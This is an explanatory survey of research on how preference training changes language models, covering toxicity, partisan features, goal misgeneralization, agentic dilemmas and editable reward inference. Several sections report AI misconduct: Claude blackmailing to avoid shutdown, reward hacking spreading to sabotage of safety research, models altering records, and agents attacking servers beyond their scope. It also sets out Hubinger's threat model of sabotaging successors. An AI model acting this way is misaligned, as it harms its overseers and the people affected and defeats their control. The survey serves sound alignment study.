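Most of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. Toxicity fell because the decreases outweighed the increases.

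The table's last column shows what happened when Yang and colleagues patched every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. They sort these neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. A neuron with negative activity pushes in the opposite direction to its vector. Patching all four groups reproduced between 85 and 121 percent of DPO's effect. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups include more than half of all MLP neurons and were selected because their contribution to toxicity had fallen.

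Another experiment is more convincing because it used nothing from the DPO-trained models. The team took the 55 percent of neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction and changed each one's activity by 1 percent, lowering it if the neuron's vector pointed toward toxicity and raising it if the vector pointed away. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, although one measure of text quality fell further than it did under DPO. Small changes across many neurons are therefore enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity.

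The patching experiments covered only the MLP neurons and gave each one a single average value for all prompts, so they miss changes that depend on the prompt. The results also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, many vectors pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the four groups no longer made clear sense.

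Both teams suspect that the KL constraint causes training to spread the change so thinly. Lee and colleagues describe the constraint as discouraging large changes to any one weight. But it applies to output probabilities, not weights, so it doesn't by itself favor many small changes over one large change with the same outputs. The example of Model A suggests a simpler explanation, which is that gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the score. When thousands of neurons each have a slight effect, small adjustments across them can add up to most of the change in the model's outputs.

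### What happens to partisan language

Developers would be happy for a model to lose its capacity for insults, but they have more reason to keep its knowledge of party politics, because describing a dispute fairly requires knowing what each side says. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what happened to this knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model with Meta's Instruct version.

Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, some political ("Abortion access in America should be...") and some not, such as one about the best way to cook a steak. The base model often took a side. For example, it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. The Instruct model described the Foundation from the outside and listed its positions.

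To measure partisanship in the activations, Tam used a probe from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). The probe was trained to distinguish Republican from Democratic text using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the Instruct model's activations at layer 18 of 32. Positive scores are on the Republican side. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39, so the spread shrank from 1.75 to 0.40.

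Tam then trained a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activations into 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five features with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or support for progressive laws. These five were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model. The Instruct model also used far fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706.

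A feature that is inactive on these prompts might still influence the text if something activated it. Tam tested this by adding the directions of two of the five features to each model's activations while it wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model completed a sentence about federal diversity programs by calling them a joke, while the Instruct model gave its usual neutral description. Tam thinks training stopped partisan concepts from affecting the model's output but did not remove them.

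The steering experiment is the most informative part of the study because it tests causation, while the other results are correlations. But it is better evidence that the link between the partisan representation and the model's output is weaker than that the link is severed. It covered only two policy features and 12 prompts, and the companion paper found that the probe's overall partisan direction still affected what the Instruct model wrote. Steering also moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but this is guaranteed by arithmetic, since adding the same vector to any activations changes their score by the same amount. It therefore doesn't support Tam's conclusion that the representation still responds.

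The fourfold figure is also hard to interpret. Tam fitted the probe to the Instruct model, so its scores may not measure partisanship in the base model, as the paper warns. Even the Instruct model's scores partly reflect things other than partisanship. They averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although the model's text was balanced. About two-thirds of that average came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the features' net contribution came from a single feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points.

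The study also doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. Meta produced the Instruct version from the base model through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which keeps only the best of several sampled answers) and DPO. Any of these could have taught the model to list both sides of an issue. The study also covers only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose developer wanted neutral answers. A model trained to give opinionated answers might have quite different internals.

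### Equal behavior, unequal readability

Tam knew to look for partisanship, but an auditor often won't know what to look for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that the chance of noticing an unexpected behavior in a model's activations depends on how the model acquired it. The study used 61 models of about 1 billion parameters, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks: holding false beliefs about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

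The team used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model, either through DPO or by training on example conversations or documents about the quirk, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added the quirk during the DPO stage of the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior would arise by accident. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirk with four tools.

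One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle examined activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and another model tried to identify the quirk from its answers. It succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent of the time when the quirk came from the normal DPO stage. The quirks in those models were also among the hardest to identify with steering. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, was the exception and did better on the version that preferred Italian food.

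The ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data clearly reduced the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, clearly increased it in two, and made little difference in the other four. Retraining with the data in a different order hardly changed the results, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the team checked this only for the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect.

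The models are small and their quirks simple, and a behavior learned during pretraining may leave different traces. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the toxicity studies, whose models went through DPO on toxicity alone. Ordinary preference training covers thousands of topics at once, and its effects on any one concept could be much harder to find.

The changes that general preference data makes inside a model also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B's score on a general chat benchmark barely changed, from 6.33 before this training to 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO, a method that learns from answers labeled individually as good or bad. But a probe became better at distinguishing preferred from rejected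 answers after KTO and worse after DPO. It also became worse after DPO in the Qwen model, while SmolLM3 didn't follow the same pattern.

Training on preferences may have made them harder to read, but the probe detects only what a simple linear classifier can pick up. Sinha and colleagues also didn't test which activations the models use to choose their words. The training methods needed different versions of the dataset, so the choice of method may not explain all of the difference.

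### Is the change superficial?

Researchers often describe this kind of training as superficial. The idea goes back to a 2023 hypothesis that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence for it. Developers can adapt a pretrained model by training it on very few examples (1,000 in one well-known case), by training a small fraction of its weights, or by using a well-designed prompt without any training. Critics, including Lambert, reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving with far more training than the hypothesis would suggest.

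Part of the disagreement comes from vague words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity they call task complexity:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use a model with weights θ

In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from a very long one to a short one. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

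A short program can still change a model's decisions completely. For example, a few bytes of code can reverse every yes-or-no answer without changing the model's knowledge. Program length measures how much information an adaptation adds, not how much of the decision logic it changes.

"Superficial" describes the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics fairly well, at least at first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with automatically checked answers instead of preferences. A short run mainly strengthened late-layer features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 17.5 percent, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. When the team resumed training for another 2,000 steps, the share correct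 in any format rose from 30 to 41 percent, so a longer run also improved the model's reasoning.

Comparisons between base models and finished assistants show that post-training changes some parts of a model more than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to map where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Llama's maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests was different. The handling of facts did change somewhat. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the finished one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new ways of representing the same facts.

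A model can therefore retain a concept that now has less effect on its output. After DPO, GPT-2 still has its toxic vectors, but they contribute less to the next word. Llama's Instruct version can still represent partisan rhetoric, but features that made the base model take a side had little visible effect on the Instruct version's text. These are changes to the decision logic, even if the concepts remain intact. A probe alone can miss them, because it may detect the concept equally well before and after training. To find out whether the concept still influences the output, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes.

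## Does the trained behaviour hold in situations nobody rated?

Researchers can also test what a model relies on by changing the situation instead of its activations. Two policies can agree on every rated case but choose differently in a new case where their criteria conflict.

A classic example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

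CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, with ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The reward models for Tien and colleagues' robots, by contrast, had learned the wrong reward. Better labels on the same CoinRun levels wouldn't have helped, because a rater who wanted the agent to get the coin would have made the same choices as one who wanted it to reach the wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them in pursuit of something other than the reward it was trained on. To make this precise, they ask how likely a run τ would be if a goal-seeking agent had produced it:

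p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The sum covers all the reward functions R under consideration. η(R) is the plausibility of each one beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave this way. A similar sum over policies that pursue no goal gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average higher than p_device. The definition concerns only behavior, so it doesn't require the network to represent a goal. Bayes' rule then estimates which goal fits:

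η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behaviour on the training levels, but they can predict different behaviour on a new level. Suppose that on a level with the coin in the middle, a coin-seeking agent would run past the coin 5 percent of the time and an end-seeking agent would do so 90 percent of the time. Observing one run past the coin then multiplies the odds of "reach the end" over "get the coin" by 18.

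Training on more varied levels largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, even though an agent that ignored those coins would have lost at most 2 percent of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

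Sometimes the training data are equally consistent with two different choices in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem, which matched the original target in color but not in shape, in 89 percent of 102 trials.

### One set of examples, two lessons

When training examples fit more than one value, a language model's earlier training can determine which one it learns. Anthropic trained models on documents that described different values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. After that, each model expressed the value from its own documents in areas the examples never covered, such as art, transportation and political opinions. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted from the cheese examples alone which value a model would apply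 elsewhere.

Marks and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build a model with a hidden objective. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), they first trained it on synthetic documents about a "reward model sycophant", an AI with a particular set of habits. They then trained the model to show some of these habits, and it acquired the others as well. Someone who examined only the second stage would have had no reason to expect the extra habits, because it was the documents that linked them to the trained ones.

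### Preferences on a new subject

The effects of preference training often transfer only partly to new situations. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. The table shows how often a judging model preferred Llama's summary to the reference summary. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

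| Training, on Reddit data only | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

In a study by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO added 30 points to the fine-tuned model's win rate on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so nearly three-quarters of its benefit transferred. They nonetheless conclude that DPO over-specializes, because its win rate is 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO's is only 4 points lower. But the base model already had a gap of 29 points. All three methods did about equally well on news, so GRPO's gap is smaller because it did worse on Reddit.

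Judges can also miss a model's failure to adapt. Models trained on engineers' answers seemed to do as well on cooking questions as on engineering ones, but they often still answered like engineers, for example by treating a roast as a problem of heat and fat. When the judge was told to penalize answers in the wrong style, the win rate of models trained only on engineering data fell by 3 to 4 points.

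Safety training transferred well in at least one case. After OLMo 3 7B was trained on answers about cybercrime, each labeled desirable or undesirable, its share of safe answers to prompts about violence and physical harm rose from 48 to 76 percent, slightly above its score on cybercrime.

Training on the new subject worked best for summaries. Using a larger model's summaries of news articles as the preferred answers raised DPO's win rate on those articles to 78.5 percent. But the trained model also copied the larger model's habits. About a tenth of its summaries followed the same template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 percent of the human summaries.

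### From giving answers to taking actions

Switching from chatting to acting is a bigger change for a model than switching to a new subject. Anthropic has tested models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials.

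Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats without tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that act on their own. The researchers suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on its pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI.

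Several results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness also reduced misbehavior, so it's less likely that such training had been rewarding it. But none of these experiments varied the amount of RLHF data, so the evidence that the data was insufficient is indirect.

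Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of using supervised fine-tuning to fix the problem. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
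| The same, with almost three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising because every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe this model did not assess behavior well in such situations. A reward model can thus have the same gap in its training as the policy.

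In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. Training on this data achieved its result with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic's later models no longer blackmail anyone in the original test. Yet when Anthropic tested frontier models in new simulated workplaces, it found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

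Even superficial variety in training helped. When the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness training, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved noticeably faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned AIs changed behavior on tests that resembled the documents, but not on tests where the model had to act. Anthropic's results were better, possibly because its documents or later training were different.

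### Misbehavior that spreads

In those dilemmas, the model misbehaved where its training had left a gap. Training that rewards one kind of misbehavior can also produce others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, taught models about reward hacks and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. At about the time the models learned to hack, they also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

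Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. Misaligned behavior such as blackmail and framing a colleague rose in other evaluations as the model learned to hack the coding tests, but not in runs where it never learned to.

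They then tried to prevent the link between reward hacking and misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It described hacking favorably, defended its view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't trained on the documents.

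An investigator relying on the model's stated views would have predicted wrongly. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked hacking to consequentialist ethics, the view that an act should be judged by its results. Llama had no strong association between the two beforehand, and this time learning to hack did make its answers more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. The researchers used only one model and one set of tasks, and their documents contained much less text than a developer might use.

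Where misbehavior spreads may be partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the harmful training prompts. In all twelve settings, the closer a test prompt was, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training. A developer could measure this before training, but only for situations that someone has thought to include.

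### Good behavior spreads too

Trained behaviour can also transfer in ways the developer wants. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training.

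The model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly worse on three. Sixteen of the tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of those, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to do well on artificial tests. The average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points.

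In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The trained model also resisted hostile prompts better than the ordinary model. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions. The trained model did become more cautious, refusing 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. But refusals don't explain the main result, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted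 only questions both models had answered.

The rewards in this study came from written criteria for each conversation, not from people choosing between answers. Criteria for beneficial behavior led to significant gains on seven of ten tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten. So the gains depended on what the reward measured. Comparing answers by equally specific criteria might work as well, but the study didn't test that.

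Later training can weaken good behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, models trained on a constitution were then trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though the constitution prohibited gaming evaluations. They still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks, which were unlike the new training. Continuing, alongside the coding tasks, to reward the models for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

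Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference in that experiment, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found explanations very helpful. The two results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behavior carried over to new situations, and they state that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

### Does good behavior now say much about later models?

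Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that current models were "pretty well aligned" but that this was only limited evidence about future ones. In his view, developers had so far faced the easy version of the problem, because people could still check a model's work by reading it, and misaligned models were easy to spot because they stated bad intentions in their reasoning or behaved outrageously in tests. Developers can correct failures they can see, but a system more capable than its overseers could fail in ways they can't recognize, so they would need to know that it behaves well for the right reasons.

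In early 2024, Hubinger described three possible sources of serious misalignment. He thought pretraining alone had a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic problem, an estimate he has since lowered to between 1 and 5 percent. He put the chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally select a harmful persona at 10 to 15 percent. His greatest worry, at 20 to 25 percent, was extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gaining resources and influence, and they may turn a model into an agent with lasting goals of its own. In late 2025, he thought too little of this training had been done to test the idea.

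The most detailed optimistic reply to the post came from a commenter named Adrià. He argued that progress is gradual, so developers can learn from failures, and each well-behaved model can help oversee a successor that is only slightly more capable. He also expected harmful personas to remain recognizable, because they come from human writing and nothing in that writing shows how a real superintelligence would behave.

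Hubinger agreed that this might work but saw two problems. A misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself if it could sabotage safety research or shape its successor. He also thought the gap between one model and the next was growing, which would make each step of oversight harder than the last.

Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, disputed that the gap was growing. That index rises roughly in a straight line over time. The length of tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially, but it too is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hubinger replied that AI companies' revenue was also growing exponentially. None of these measures directly shows whether a weaker model can reliably judge a stronger one's work.

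Adrià's best evidence was an experiment in which people with AI assistance successfully supervised a stronger model. A skeptical commenter replied that the people and the AI had complementary skills, and that this advantage would disappear if AI became better than people at everything. The experiment therefore supports his plan for models with uneven abilities, but gives it much less support for models that surpass people in every skill.

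A far more pessimistic commenter rejected Hubinger's starting point, arguing that a model can play a kind character without having preferences that would remain good if it had many more options. CoinRun shows that good behavior in familiar situations can hide unintended preferences, but it doesn't show that current language models have them. The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues are some evidence against the commenter's view, since a model that had learned only narrow habits from health conversations shouldn't have cheated less at coding.

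*It's Just a Small Weapon*, published a year after Hubinger's post, cites two incidents in which models misbehaved. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Both cases weaken the claim that models are already well aligned, but they fit Hubinger's description of the easy version of the problem, because investigators could read what had gone wrong in the models' reasoning. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, one of Kutasov's co-authors, making the same distinction. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman.

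## Do people gain control when they can see and correct the inferred reasons?

A rater who only picks between answers doesn't see which reasons a model has inferred from those picks. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) put such inferences into plain sentences, showed them to people after each choice, and let people correct them. They ran two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each. In three of four tests, the corrections improved a model's predictions of a person's other choices by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the fourth, people preferred the corrected model although it predicted no better.

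### Turning choices into sentences that people can edit

The method starts with a set of options, such as 100 films. An embedding model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. Two films differ on nearly all of these numbers, so a single choice between them reveals little about what mattered to the person choosing. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look for a short list of qualities that people might care about.

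The method starts with 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons someone might choose the first option and five for the second. The model then groups all the reasons into themes and condenses the most common themes into 10 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. The dimensions include privacy, efficiency and moral integrity for moral dilemmas, and humor, suspense and emotional depth for films.

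The next step links each name to a direction in the encoder's representation. The language model compares options on one dimension at a time, judging for example which of two films is funnier, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into a score for every option. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, then finds the direction that best predicts the scores. Ten numbers, one per direction, describe how two options differ.

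After each choice, participants see sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity" about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most. In one version of the task they keep or remove each sentence, and in the other they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The average level for each dimension, with removed sentences counting as zero, gives weights θ̄ that represent the person's edits. The researchers rescale θ̄ to the same overall size as the weights they get from the choices alone.

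The final weights θ are those that minimize

−Σ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here uₜ lists the ten differences between the options in choice t, and yₜ is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 if they picked the second. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, the second discourages large weights, and the third pulls the weights toward the person's edits. μ sets the strength of that pull, and when μ = 0 the edits have no effect.

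This formula treats an edit as more evidence about the person, so removing an inference doesn't set its weight to zero. Suppose someone compares 20 pairs of films that always differ by one unit of action, picks the film with more action 15 times, and removes the inference about action every time. If we ignore λ and the other dimensions, the choices alone give action a weight of 1.10. The removals lower it to 0.88 with μ = 1 and to 0.74 with μ = 2. Someone who wanted action not to count at all would need the developer to make μ very large.

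### Better predictions and happier participants are different results

Each participant made 20 choices in one of three randomly assigned conditions. For the group that saw no inferences, the researchers compared a model that used the ten named dimensions with one that used ten random directions. For the two groups that edited inferences, they compared each person's model with and without the edits, using the named dimensions in both. The gains from editing are therefore in addition to the gain from the named dimensions.

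The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points. The live settings are the values of μ and λ used during the experiment. The researchers chose the tuned settings afterward by cross-validation, selecting them on some participants and measuring accuracy on others. The last two columns show how participants compared two profiles of their preferences on a six-point scale and how they rated a prediction from each model. Positive numbers favor the model with the named dimensions or the edits.

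| Condition | People | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, live settings | Preference for profile | Difference in prediction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | +7.3 | not analyzed | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, pick a level | 151 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | +4.6 | not analyzed | +2.17 |
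| Films, keep or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, pick a level | 146 | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

The largest gain from editing was 4.5 points, or about one more correct prediction in every 22 choices. The paper's effect sizes imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.4 points for that gain. For picking a level, the intervals are about 0.1 to 4.5 points on dilemmas and 0.8 to 4.4 on films. For keeping or removing inferences about films, the interval is −2.1 to 0.7, so any benefit was small at best. With the live settings, only keeping or removing inferences about dilemmas improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.012).

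Participants, by contrast, favored the edited model on every measure, all by statistically significant margins. They judged the models under the live settings, where edits about films improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.1 or 0.5 points. Yet the film groups preferred the edited profiles most strongly, likely in part because an edited profile repeats what the person has just told the system. People's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that the model now predicts them better.

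Predictive accuracy may also be the wrong standard for judging some edits. A participant who removes "You love action intensity" may think the inference is false, or may think it is true but want different recommendations. In the second case, a successful edit should make the model worse at predicting what they pick. Participants weren't asked which they meant, so the film result could reflect mistaken edits, a wish for different recommendations, or edits that added nothing new.

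Edits helped most when the model had seen few choices. At the live settings, the models with and without edits converged as choices accumulated, so the edits partly substituted for choices the person hadn't made yet. The large gains from the named dimensions were measured against random directions, which are easy to beat. With the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most, the model predicted film choices about as well as with the named dimensions, but predicted dilemma choices less well. So for films, the names didn't cause the gain, but they made the model readable without making it less accurate.

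### Reasons that are missing from the list

Each of these very small models has ten weights, describes one person, and uses an encoder that training never changes. Nobody trained a chatbot on the edited weights, so the experiments don't show whether a policy trained on the corrected reward would reflect the correction.

The named dimensions also cover only part of how the options differ. They capture 15 percent of the variation in the encoder's representation for both dilemmas and films. In analyses without participants, they capture 17 percent for wines, but the 15 named dimensions for chatbot answers capture only 6 percent. The researchers' figures imply that the best 15 unnamed directions for chatbot answers would capture about 43 percent. Much of this variation may not matter to anyone, so the 6 percent isn't the share of people's preferences that the named dimensions can explain.

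The list for chatbot answers has a more serious gap. Its 15 dimensions include clarity, depth, formality and even sustainability, but not correctness. A rater who picked an answer because it was correct might see clarity and depth as the inferred reasons. They could remove those reasons but couldn't replace them with the real one, because raters can correct only the criteria that a person or model has listed.

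### Asking for reasons without showing any inferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues had no group that gave reasons without first seeing the model's inferences, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of inspecting those inferences from the benefit of answering extra questions. Earlier studies show that extra questions alone can help.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred. They then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible. If θ_f is the weight on feature f and d_f is the size of the difference between the two drives on that feature, the chance that someone names f is

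P(f) = exp(β θ_f d_f) / Σ exp(β θᵢ dᵢ)

where the sum covers all the features and β is higher for people who answer more reliably.

Answers to such a question can distinguish between weights that fit the same choices. In the earlier example, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on accuracy and length fit the choices equally well. With β = 1, a rater with the first set of weights would name accuracy 88 percent of the time, one with the second 50 percent, and one with the third 12 percent. Asking for reasons on the existing pairs therefore separates these raters just as well as collecting choices on new pairs that set accuracy against length would.

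Ten people answered 20 questions of each kind. In new situations, they chose the drive based on their answers to the richer questions 74 percent of the time. However, each richer question required two answers, so the comparison doesn't control for effort. In a pilot, people also chose between drives more consistently when they had to name a feature. That may be because the algorithm then picked drives that differed in only a few ways, which made them easier to compare.

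*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only color and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant to that choice. It then adds a copy of the comparison in which the mushrooms' weights are swapped but the same mushroom is preferred. In a study with 36 people, this approach produced accurate reward models from fewer comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered.

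The participants followed scoring rules from the researchers, so they knew exactly which features counted. With real preferences, a person who forgets to mention a reason would teach the model that the reason doesn't matter. Peng and colleagues also note that some features are hard to swap in text. Exchanging the weights of two mushrooms is simple, but it is hard to exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

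Asking raters for more detail may not burden them much. The 12 people who compared mushrooms, compared each feature and described their reasons reported no more frustration than the 12 who only compared mushrooms. A third group of 12 compared mushrooms and features but didn't describe their reasons, and they found the task more frustrating even though they had less to do. With groups this small, chance may explain the difference.

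### Correcting a model's explanation

Neither of those methods shows people what the model has learned, which matters most when the model relies on something nobody would think to mention. A rater asked why a picture shows a shoe won't say that the shade of a few pixels in the corner is irrelevant, but could object if they saw that the model was using those pixels.

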